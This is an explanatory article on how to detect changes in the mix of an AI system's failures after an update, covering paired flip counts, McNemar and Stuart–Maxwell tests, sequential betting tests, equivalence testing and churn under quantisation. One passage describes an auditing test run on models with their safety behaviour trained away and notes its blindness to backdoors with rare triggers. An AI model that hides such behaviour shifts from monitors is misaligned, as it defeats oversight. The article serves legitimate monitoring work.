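# Detecting shifts in the composition of failures after an AI system update

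## How an unchanged error rate can hide changed failures

An update is any change that replaces one deployed version of an AI system with another. Examples include new model weights, compression (shrinking a model so that it costs less to run), a reworded prompt, a different threshold for blocking requests, and a revision of the software around the model. The simplest check on an update is the error rate, the share of requests that fail. If the rate is the same before and after, an operator may conclude that little has changed.

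An AI system's failures can change substantially after an update even if its error rate doesn't, because the error rate measures only how often the system fails. The *composition of failures* is how a system's failures divide among types of failure, inputs and groups of people. Two versions can each fail on 5% of requests and have almost no failures in common.

The mix of failures can change even when the model itself does not. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle, and a new standing instruction to keep replies short. Developers who used the same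 models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

### Three ways the composition can change

Failures can move from some inputs to others while their number stays put. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MORSE*, report a clean case. Their system answers questions about streaming video, and an automated editor rewrites the software that stores video frames and retrieves them for the model, whose weights stay frozen. One revision added hints from an action classifier to help with questions about brief hand movements. Of the 21 training questions that the revision targeted, it fixed 6. It fixed 1 other question and broke 7, so the score on the 780 training questions did not move at all. (On a separate set of 388 questions,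 the set that decides whether a revision stays, it fixed 5 and broke 2.)

Running both versions on the same inputs is a *paired comparison*, and it makes such movement visible. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong a *negative flip*. A *positive flip* goes the other way. Negative flips as a share of all inputs give the *negative flip rate*, and flips of both kinds as a share of all inputs give the *churn*. The link to the error rate is one line of arithmetic:

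change in error rate = (negative flips − positive flips) ÷ number of inputs

An update that introduces as many failures as it fixes leaves the error rate unchanged, whether there are seven of each or seven thousand. Some of this churn appears even when nobody intended a change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and found identical accuracy but different results on 10.4% of the images. The *noise floor* is the amount of change that appears when someone compares a version with itself or with a retrained copy.

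Failures can also change in kind. A *failure type* is a named class of failure, such as a wrong answer, an unjustified refusal or an invented source. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI lists as its successor, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. If every question without a right answer counts as a failure, the failure rate rises only from 76% to 78%, but the share of failures that are wrong answers falls from nearly all to a third.

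Whether a declined question counts as a failure depends on the *grader*, the person, program or model that decides whether an output failed and assigns its failure type. A change of grader can look like a change in the system. *Gordis Epidemiology*, a textbook, gives an example from death statistics. US death rates from diabetes dropped sharply in 1949 because officials stopped counting every death certificate that mentioned diabetes anywhere and began counting only those that listed it as the underlying cause.

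Finally, failures can shift between groups of people. The *subgroup gap* is the difference in error rate between two groups. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines how reliably an audit can detect whether an update has widened or narrowed this gap. A change meant to improve overall accuracy can introduce failures for particular groups, according to *Basics of Disaggregated Analysis*, a guide to the model comparison tool Responsible AI Tracker.

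### A worked example

Suppose an assistant answers questions and cites its sources. The old and new versions each serve 10,000 requests and fail on 500. For each version, group A makes 9,000 of the requests and group B makes 1,000.

| | Failures, old | Failures, new | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 150 | 3% → 1.5% | 60% → 30% |
| Unjustified refusals | 150 | 100 | 1.5% → 1% | 30% → 20% |
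| Invented sources | 50 | 250 | 0.5% → 2.5% | 10% → 50% |
| All types | 500 | 500 | 5% → 5% | 100% |
| Group A (9,000 requests) | 450 | 360 | 5% → 4% | 90% → 72% |
| Group B (1,000 requests) | 50 | 140 | 5% → 14% | 10% → 28% |

The update lowers group A's failure rate, but group B's nearly triples, and the gap between them grows from zero to ten percentage points. Group A still has more failures, 360 against 140, so a team that reads a random sample of failures will mostly see group A's.

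These counts don't show whether the invented sources fall mainly on group B, although at least 110 of the 250 must fall on group A, since group B has only 140 failures of any type. They also don't show how many requests flipped. If both versions answered the same 10,000 requests, at least 90 requests in group B began failing and at least 90 in group A stopped failing, so the churn is at least 1.8%. If no request failed under both versions, 500 flipped in each direction and the churn is 10%. A request that fails under both versions doesn't count as a flip, even if it fails first with a wrong answer and then with an invented source.

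The comparison so far ignores severity. It treats a refusal that delays someone by a minute the same as an invented court case that ends up in a legal filing. One can account for severity by giving each failure type a weight and adding up the weights. With 1 for a refusal, 3 for a wrong answer and 5 for an invented source, the total harm in the example rises from 1,300 to 1,800, or 38%, while the count of failures stays at 500. But swapping the last two weights, on the grounds that readers can check a source and will often miss a plausible wrong answer, makes the total fall from 1,800 to 1,600. Whether the update increased total harm therefore depends on the weights, which are a judgement about consequences and can't be derived from a log of failures. OpenAI makes a judgement of this kind about the SimpleQA results when it calls errors worse than abstentions.

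Epidemiologists have long used such weights. *Gordis Epidemiology* describes years of potential life lost, a measure that subtracts the age at death from a fixed age, usually 75, so a death at 50 counts for 25 years and a death at 1 counts for 74. In the United States in 2020, heart disease killed 696,962 people and unintentional injuries killed 200,955, but injuries ranked first by years of potential life lost.

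### Shares and rates

The last two columns of the table show rate and share. The rate is the chance that a request ends in a given failure, and the share is the fraction of all failures that belong to one type or group. In the example, they move together because the total stays at 500 and each type's rate is its share multiplied by 5%.

A failure type's share of all failures can change while its rate per request stays the same, because the share also depends on the total number of failures. Suppose a further update cuts wrong answers from 150 to 50 and changes nothing else. Total failures drop to 400. Invented sources still occur in 250 of 10,000 requests, but their share of failures rises from 50% to 62.5%. Someone who looked only at shares would report that the problem with invented sources had grown. A share can also fall while the rate stays the same. In a hypothetical population in *Gordis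 Epidemiology*, deaths from heart disease double while cancer still kills 20 in every 1,000 people, so cancer's share of deaths falls from 25% to 16.7%.

Anyone who knows the overall failure rate can convert a failure type's share of all failures into a rate. Without the number of requests, or of people at risk, this conversion isn't possible. Roman, Beral and colleagues, in *A comparison of standardized and proportional mortality ratios*, note that studies based on shares of deaths have a reputation for unreliability for this reason. But across the 30 British occupational groups they compared, measures based on shares had an almost constant relationship to measures based on rates, linked by each group's overall mortality. Shares therefore do carry information about risk, but only relative to an overall level that has to be found separately.

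### When the use changes and the model does not

The mix of failures can change without an update. For example, a model might fail on 5% of health questions, always by refusing without justification, and on 5% of requests for a reading list, always by inventing a source. In a week with 7,000 health questions and 3,000 reading list requests, it produces 350 unjustified refusals and 150 invented sources. In a week with 4,000 and 6,000, the same model produces 200 and 300. The error rate is 5% in both weeks, but a chart of failure types would look as if the model had changed.

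The mix of tasks people bring to an AI system can change substantially from one day to the next. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal conversations made up about 35% of use on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An operator who compares a Friday on the old version with a Saturday on the new one is therefore comparing the versions on different mixes of work.

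Slower drifts are harder to notice. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Student holidays explain some of the drop in coursework, and an influx of casual users also changed the mix. But the February sample coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, so a raw comparison of failures across those months would mix the effect of the model with the effect of changes in usage over the same period. The user population can change too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users with typically feminine names had come to account for more than half of use, after rough parity the year before.

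The remedy is to hold the mix of requests fixed by choosing a reference mix, multiplying each group's failure rate by that group's share of the reference mix, and adding the results. *Gordis Epidemiology* applies this method, called direct adjustment, to a hypothetical population of 900,000 in which the death rate rises from 96 to 126 per 100,000 even though the rate falls in every age group. The overall rate rises because the population has aged, with twice as many people over 70. When each period's age-specific rates are applied to one standard population, the death rate falls from 124.3 to 101.7 per 100,000.

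In the worked example, if group B grows from 1,000 requests to 2,000 and group A shrinks from 9,000 to 8,000, the new version's failures rise from 500 to 600 and group B's share of them rises from 28% to 47%, with no change in the model. Weighting the two groups' failure rates by the original mix (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14%) brings the overall failure rate back to 5%.

The choice of reference mix can determine whether the new version looks better or worse than the old one. The old version fails 5% of the time for both groups, so its total is 5% under any mix. The new version's total is 4.5% if group B makes 5% of requests, and 6% if it makes 20%. The error rate in the example is unchanged only because the split is 90/10. This is a good reason to look at the separate rates before any adjusted total, as *Gordis Epidemiology* also advises.

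Adjustment only removes differences that somebody recorded. In Anthropic's March figures, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, as judged by Claude. Within the same narrow tasks, the gap was still about 3 points. Holding the mix of tasks fixed would not remove that remaining gap, so an influx of new users could still look like a decline in the model.

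### Where the methods come from

Most methods for detecting such shifts come from four fields. One of them, research on model updates, contributes the paired comparison, which tests both versions on identical inputs so that the mix of inputs stays fixed. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to six updates of commercial AI services and found 63 cases in which an update improved average performance but worsened it on a recognisable subset of the data, such as black-and-white photographs.

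Software engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for much longer. They call a deterioration after an update a *regression*, and they guard against it by rerunning a suite of tests after each change. The results show which tests failed.

Drug safety regulators have much poorer evidence. They receive reports that a patient took a medicine and came to harm, usually without a reliable count of everyone who took it, so they cannot work out a rate. They can instead look for *disproportionality*, meaning a failure type or group that makes up a larger share of the reports about one product or version than of the comparison reports. Such an excess is a *signal*, which warrants investigation but does not prove a cause. A share can rise only because other failures fell, so the fall in wrong answers from 150 to 50 would be enough to make invented sources stand out.

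Medical device surveillance also relies heavily on reports of harm, but devices are more like AI systems because manufacturers can keep revising them and their software after sale. An investigator has to know which version was running when the harm occurred to attribute the harm to an update.

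## What statistical tests can and cannot detect

When both versions run on the same inputs, each input has one of four results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | both right | negative flips (*b*) |
| Old version wrong | positive flips (*c*) | both wrong |

Equal accuracy means only that *b* = *c*. The accuracy limits how large the two numbers can be but does not determine their size.

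If two versions are each 95% accurate, negative flips can range from zero, when both fail on exactly the same inputs, to 5% of all inputs, when they have no failures in common. If their errors are independent, the figure is 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%, which is close to the worst case because rare errors seldom coincide by chance. In general, the negative flip rate at this accuracy is 4.75% × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results. On 10,000 requests, that is about 48 negative flips at a correlation of 0.9 and about 238 at 0.5.

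Correlations vary this much in practice. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared neighbouring models in the top ten of a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The third and fourth models were 0.10 percentage points apart with a correlation of 0.99, while the sixth and seventh were 0.08 points apart with a correlation of only 0.49. A reader of the leaderboard could not tell these two cases apart. These were different models rather than versions of one, but the same arithmetic applies to versions.

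### McNemar's test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that nothing has changed. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%.

The standard test for paired right-or-wrong results is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Its null hypothesis is that the two versions have the same true accuracy, and its statistic is

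(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

McNemar's test squares the difference between the numbers of negative and positive flips, then divides by their sum. If the null hypothesis is true, the result exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 60 negative and 40 positive flips, it is 400 ÷ 100 = 4, which is just significant. With 500 of each it is zero, as it is with 5 of each. The test therefore can't detect a shift in the composition of failures if the total number of failures stays the same, however large the shift.

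McNemar's test works well for its intended purpose, detecting a change in overall accuracy. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version to check whether compression has damaged a language model. The new version is less accurate if and only if more than half of all flips are negative (from right to wrong), so the test compares the number of negative flips with what a fair coin would give. With typical figures for compressed models, an analyst who ignored the pairing of answers to the same question would overestimate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. On a suite of about 20,000 questions, the paired test could detect a drop of 0.3 percentage points in a large model.

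A test for a decline in accuracy can miss a change in which questions a model gets wrong. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 42.43% on 25,282 questions, and a copy compressed to 8-bit numbers scored 42.48%. The p-value for a decline was 0.60. But 8.71% of the answers flipped, with about 1,100 going from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. Rerunning the original model, or serving it with different software or hardware, flipped only 1.3% to 2.8% of them.

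Kübler and colleagues conclude that the compressed model raises no concern about accuracy, and they argue against judging a model by its flips because even a harmless rerun produces some. They're right about accuracy, but the p-value of 0.60 doesn't show whether the same questions still fail. The 8.71% flip rate is the important number for that, and estimating how much of it is noise requires repeated sampling from each version.

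### Tests that can detect a shift under a flat total

If a grader has sorted the failures into types, the paired table can have a row and a column for each type. The table below uses this layout for the worked example, in which each version fails on 500 of 10,000 requests. The overlap between the two sets of failures is the largest possible given the earlier figures, so 410 requests fail under both versions.

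| Old version (rows), new version (columns) | Right | Wrong answer | Refusal | Invented source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,410 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 9,500 |
| Wrong answer | 40 | 150 | 0 | 110 | 300 |
| Refusal | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| Invented source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 9,500 | 150 | 100 | 250 | 10,000 |

There are 90 flips in each direction, so McNemar's statistic is zero. The Stuart–Maxwell test extends McNemar's test to tables like this one. Its null hypothesis is that each type is equally common under both versions. The statistic is dᵀS⁻¹d, where the vector d holds the change in the count of each failure type, here 150, 50 and −200. The matrix S estimates how much those changes would vary by chance. Each diagonal entry of S is the number of requests that moved into or out of one type, and each other entry is minus the number that moved between two types.

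With *k* categories, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, which determine how large a value chance can produce. Here, four categories give three degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 7.8. The statistic is 268. It includes the 110 requests that failed first with a wrong answer and then with an invented source, which a count of flips leaves out. If no request had failed under both versions, the statistic would be 193, still far above the threshold.

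*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) applies the Stuart–Maxwell test to language models that handle clinical cases by deciding, asking for more information or deferring. Given the same evidence, pairs of models chose different actions in 33.5% to 61.5% of cases. The test statistics ranged from 46.6 to 93.2 on two degrees of freedom, so the models also differed in how often they chose each action overall.

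The Stuart-Maxwell test can't detect changes that cancel out. If 100 wrong answers become refusals and 100 refusals become wrong answers, the totals and the statistic stay the same. Software documentation can mislead on this point. *Stuart-Maxwell Marginal Homogeneity Test*, a help page for the R package DescTools, gives the null hypothesis as equal movement in both directions between every pair of categories. The documentation for the Python library statsmodels gives it as equal row and column distributions, which is what the test examines. These hypotheses differ when there are three or more categories, because requests can move from A to B, B to C and C to A in equal numbers and leave every total unchanged.

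Often the two versions have served different requests, and an operator has only two separate sets of failures. An ordinary chi-square test can compare them. In the worked example, the two sets together hold 450 wrong answers, 250 refusals and 300 invented sources. If the update had not changed the mix, the expected counts for each version would be half of these totals: 225, 125 and 150. The test statistic is the sum, over all cells, of the squared gap between the actual and expected counts divided by the expected count. Wrong answers contribute 50, refusals 10 and invented sources 133, so invented sources account for most of the difference. The total of about 193 is well above 6.0, the 5% threshold for two degrees of freedom.

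Because this test compares shares of failures, a fall in wrong answers can trigger it, and so can a change in what people ask for. It also assumes that failures are independent, which isn't true if one user retries the same request forty times.

Clustering of this kind can change a test's conclusion. For the fourth and fifth models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, which were 6.6 points apart, Kotawala calculated that 432 questions would be enough to detect the gap if questions were independent. Adjusting for the 14 subject categories raised the figure to 13,621, more than the whole benchmark, because the gap came mostly from particular subjects. Such differences between subjects complicate a test of overall accuracy, but they are what someone studying the composition of failures is looking for.

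One can look for that kind of concentration directly by testing whether the direction of flips differs between groups or subjects. In the worked example with the most overlap, all 90 negative flips fall on group B and all 90 positive flips on group A. A chi-square test on those four counts (90, 0, 0 and 90) gives a statistic of 180 on one degree of freedom. If no request failed under both versions, group B would have 140 negative and 50 positive flips, group A would have 360 and 450, and the statistic would be 53. McNemar's test on the pooled data gives a statistic of zero in both cases.

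In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran a test of this kind on two real updates, using 500 MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects. Each model answered every question ten times. Cacioli classified the questions as improved, unchanged or deteriorated, excluded those that both versions always got right or always got wrong, and tested whether the proportions differed between subjects. They differed for both updates (test statistics of 26.5 and 28.6). Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but in physics only 0.66 questions improved for each one that deteriorated. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall, but in law the ratio was 0.80. The association with subject was fairly weak for both updates (0.12 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1), so most of the variation was within subjects rather than between them.

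### The cost of searching

Operators rarely know in advance which failure type or group will change, so they have reason to test every combination. With five failure types and eight groups, that means 40 tests. If nothing has changed, testing at the 5% level will still produce two false alarms on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 40 has to reach 0.125%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. However, according to Kotawala, 40 tests then require 2.11 times as many inputs to keep the same chance of detecting a real change.

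A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged results. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/40, the second with 5% × 2/40, and so on. It then flags every result up to the last one that is under its limit. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags two of them and Benjamini–Hochberg flags all five. Benjamini–Hochberg seems the better choice for a team that will go on to read the flagged conversations, since a false alarm only adds an hour of reading. Bonferroni is probably the better choice for deciding whether to withdraw a release based on one cell.

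Neither correction helps if the same data are used both to form a hypothesis and to test it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) splits the prompts in two to avoid this. A language model reads pairs of responses from one half, typically 20, and proposes a difference in behaviour between the two versions. A blinded test on the other half checks whether the difference is there, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5% across all the proposals. Researchers can therefore search for failure types that nobody has named yet.

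A test that pools all topics can miss a decline confined to one of them. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild decline in one aspect of quality on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, at any of three sampling budgets, but a monitor that separately tested each of 30 combinations of topic and quality measure detected it even after a Bonferroni correction.

As a compromise, Kübler and colleagues test the benchmark with the largest standardised drop. They simulate how large the largest drop would be if nothing had changed, which accounts for having selected that benchmark from several. For one compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B, overall accuracy fell by 0.11 points and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the largest-drop test gave 0.014. This suggests that accuracy fell on part of the benchmark set while overall accuracy barely changed. The evidence is thin,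 however, because they ran three tests on each of ten variants of this model, and a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0017.

### How many requests it takes

Serious failures are often rare, and rare failures need large samples. Suppose a failure type occurs in 0.1% of requests and an update doubles it to 0.2%. An operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the *power* of the test) at the 5% significance level, with different requests for each version. The number needed per version is

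(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second factor is the random variation in the two rates. The divisor is the square of the change to be detected, so halving the change roughly quadruples the required sample. With 23,500 requests, the operator expects about 24 failures of this type from the old version and 47 from the new. With the worked example's 10,000 requests, the expected counts are 10 and 20, and the chance of detecting the doubling is only about 45%.

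These figures are for a single test on all traffic. If the operator is also watching 39 other combinations and applies a Bonferroni correction, the test needs nearly 50,000 requests per version. If the doubling affects only a group that makes a tenth of all requests, the operator needs 235,000 requests per version to collect 23,500 from that group, before any correction.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of requests needed. If every request that failed under the old version also fails under the new one, the only flips are the new failures, and about 7,800 requests are enough. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number. Kotawala also warns of a common mistake in adjusting a standard calculator's result for pairing. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked, multiplying the unpaired sample size by 1 − ρ gives half of what the paired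 test needs. In one example, this gives 515 questions when the test needs 1,028.

Another way to shrink the test is to drop inputs that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, and found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions never changed between right and wrong. The remaining questions included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by one form of compression. Dropping the stable questions is an efficient way to measure accuracy, but it is riskier for detecting a shift in composition. The 356 missed flips were on questions where the old model had been consistently right or consistently wrong in all ten runs, so a user who relied on one of those answers would have had no warning that it might change.

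### Looking at the data as they arrive

The tests described so far assume that someone fixes the sample size, collects the data and tests them once. Operators of a live system test every day, and each test is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. Li measured the effect on simulated streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed. A conventional test at the 5% level, repeated after each new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous monitoring raised one on about 3%.

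Some tests remain valid no matter when someone stops collecting data. Many of them work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose 10% of the old version's failures were invented sources, and the null hypothesis is that this share hasn't changed. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each new failure, stakes a tenth of the current balance on an invented source at odds of nine to one. The balance is multiplied by 1.9 if the failure is an invented source and by 0.9 if it isn't. Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9), so the bettor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%. An operator can therefore check the balance after every failure and raise the alarm when it reaches 20, without the repeated checks pushing the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

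If the share has risen to 50%, as in the worked example, the money grows by about 31% per failure and typically passes 20 units after about a dozen failures, or about 240 requests. The bets are only on how failures divide among types, so a rise in the overall failure rate would not trigger the alarm. The example assumes that the operator knows the old share exactly and chose in advance to watch invented sources. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies a related idea to models that predict credit risk, taking each month's count of failed loans as given and testing which loans failed. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential tests to reports of harm.

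A continuously valid test, which lets the operator stop at any time, needs more data than a test with a fixed sample size. In Kotawala's leaderboard comparison, it needed 2.15 times as many questions. An operator who will check the results only once, after a planned number of requests, is better off with the fixed-sample test.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a betting test for changes in a model's behaviour. Both versions answer the same prompts, and an automatic scorer rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, tries to tell the two versions' scores apart and bets on the next batch. The test raises the alarm when the betting total reaches 20 units. An outside auditor could run the test because it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

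The test was tried on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with ten altered copies of each made by training away some of its safety behaviour. For the copies of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected the change within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When it compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

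The network can respond to any difference in the distribution of scores, so this test could detect a change in which a few severe lapses replace many mild ones, even if average toxicity stays the same. It would not detect toxic answers moving from one set of prompts to another if the overall distribution of scores stayed the same, because the network receives the scores without the prompts. It also could not distinguish two failure types that the scorer rates alike. Richter and colleagues note that the test isn't designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger.

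A change in the grader can also trigger an alarm. To distinguish this from a change in the product, Li has the grader repeatedly re-score 200 fixed items that people have already rated. A change in the product can't affect those scores, so if they move, the grader has changed. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the grader, scores rose by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, and never attributed it to the product. With only 50 fixed items, re-scored less often, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

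### Finding no shift and showing that there is none

A non-significant result can mean that nothing changed or that the sample was too small to detect a change. Suppose invented sources occur 10 times in 10,000 requests under the old version and 12 times in 10,000 under the new one. The difference is far from significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.06 percentage points to a rise of 0.10, so the data are compatible with a rate that has nearly doubled.

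Showing that any shift is small requires first choosing a margin that defines "small". An *equivalence test* takes as its null hypothesis that the change is at least as large as this margin. In the most common form, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, the versions pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin. In the example, they pass with a margin of 0.1 points and fail with a margin of 0.05 points, so someone who picks the margin after seeing the interval can get either result.

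*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to language models that grade essays. The preregistered prediction was that a standard measure of agreement between raters would stay within a margin, and none of the five passed. For four of them the interval excluded zero, so agreement had demonstrably changed, in one case by between 0.12 and 0.17. The result for the fifth, an update to Llama, was inconclusive, because the interval ran from −0.013 to +0.030 and established neither a change nor equivalence. Ceross and Zhu similarly sort their audits of subgroup gaps into reductions, increases, differences within the margin and inconclusive results.

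The betting test of Richter and colleagues also has a margin, which they call a tolerance, but it uses the opposite null hypothesis, that the change is *smaller* than the tolerance. An alarm is therefore evidence that the change is larger, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence that it is small. An operator who wants to promise users that an update has not changed the failures needs the equivalence test.

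That promise takes a lot of data to verify for rare failures. If a failure type occurs in 0.1% of requests and the update has no effect on it, an operator needs about 17,100 requests per version for an 80% chance of showing that the change is under 0.1 percentage points. A margin of 0.05 points takes four times as many. The operator also has to pass the test for every failure type and group that the promise covers, and the size of the smallest group usually determines how much data the operator must collect.

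## Running both versions on the same inputs

Developers can run a paired comparison before anyone uses the new version. They need only inputs with known answers and access to both versions. Researchers first counted flips this way in image classifiers. Even when Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, 3% of the test images went from right to wrong.

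*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports the same in text classifiers. In one test, models judged whether two questions mean the same thing. Moving from the language model BERT-base to the larger BERT-large raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but the negative flip rate was 2.82%, about eight times the gain.

### One count, three rates

Both of these papers divide the number of negative flips by the total number of inputs. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of inputs that the old version got right, which gives a much higher rate for the same flips. In one comparison, Llama 3 answered 951 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 got 277 of those 951 wrong. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points because about 259 other questions went from wrong to right.

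| Divide the 277 negative flips by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 3,000 | 9.2% |
| Inputs the old version got right | 951 | 29.1% |
| Negative flips expected if the two versions' errors were independent | 655 | 42% |

Dividing the number of new failures by all inputs gives the rate of new failures to expect in similar traffic. Dividing it by the number of inputs the old version got right gives the chance that a right answer someone already relies on will become wrong. Yan and colleagues proposed dividing it by the number expected if the two versions' errors were independent, so that they could compare updates of models with different error rates. For two versions of equal accuracy, this last ratio equals 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so 42% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.58.

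Even researchers can confuse these rates. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tests language models that grade how well a passage answers a search query. It reports that replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lost 28.0% of the older model's correct grades. That can't be right, because exact agreement with human graders fell by 20 points on one set of passages (from 56% to 36%) and by 21 on another (from 60% to 39%). Losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered agreement by at most 17 points. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all grades, which means the newer model lost nearly half of the older model's correct ones.

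### Compressed language models

Compression should change a model's behaviour less than any other kind of update, since its purpose is to produce a smaller copy that behaves like the original. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested whether it does. They focused on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and compared six schemes built on four methods (LLM.int8(), GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant). On fewer models and tasks, they also tested three ways of removing parts of a model: dropping its last layers, deleting individual weights, and deleting whole rows and columns of weights.

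The models were mainly the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and 01.AI's Yi (6 and 34 billion). Seven of the ten tests have short, fixed answers and cover exam questions (MMLU), school science (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). The other three require longer answers and cover maths word problems (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA) and two-turn conversations (MT-Bench).

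On the seven short-answer tests, quantisation usually changed accuracy by less than one point and rarely by more than two, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. That maximum came from Llama 2 7B on MMLU, where accuracy also fell by 2.4 points, so the change wasn't entirely hidden. But Llama 2 7B scored 77.2% on PIQA both before and after 4-bit compression, while 6.1% of its answers flipped. Similarly, Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% on GSM8K both before and after 8-bit compression, while 12.4% of its answers flipped, with 82 of the 1,319 problems changing in each direction.

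Churn depended on the scheme and the task. The most conservative scheme, which stored only the weights in 8 bits using GPTQ, flipped at most 1.4% of answers on the short-answer tests. Harder tasks generally had more flips. With 8-bit compression, the base version of Llama 2 70B flipped on 14.3% of maths problems but only 2.1% of trivia questions, though its accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points on either.

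A flip registers only when an answer crosses the line between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues also used a finer measure, *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two versions assign to each possible next token (a word or part of a word):

KL divergence = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here P(x) is the original model's probability for token x, Q(x) is the compressed model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the original model splits its probability 60–40 between two answers. If the compressed model splits it 55–45, the divergence is 0.005 and the answer stays the same. If the compressed model splits it 40–60, the divergence is 0.081 and the answer changes.

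Dutta and colleagues averaged KL divergence over the tokens of every answer option and over all questions. On MMLU, ranking the combinations of model and compression scheme by KL divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by flips, with a rank correlation of 0.981 (1 would mean an identical order). A flip count can therefore stand in for KL divergence when an operator can see a model's answers but not its probabilities. Unlike a flip count, KL divergence doesn't require knowing the right answers.

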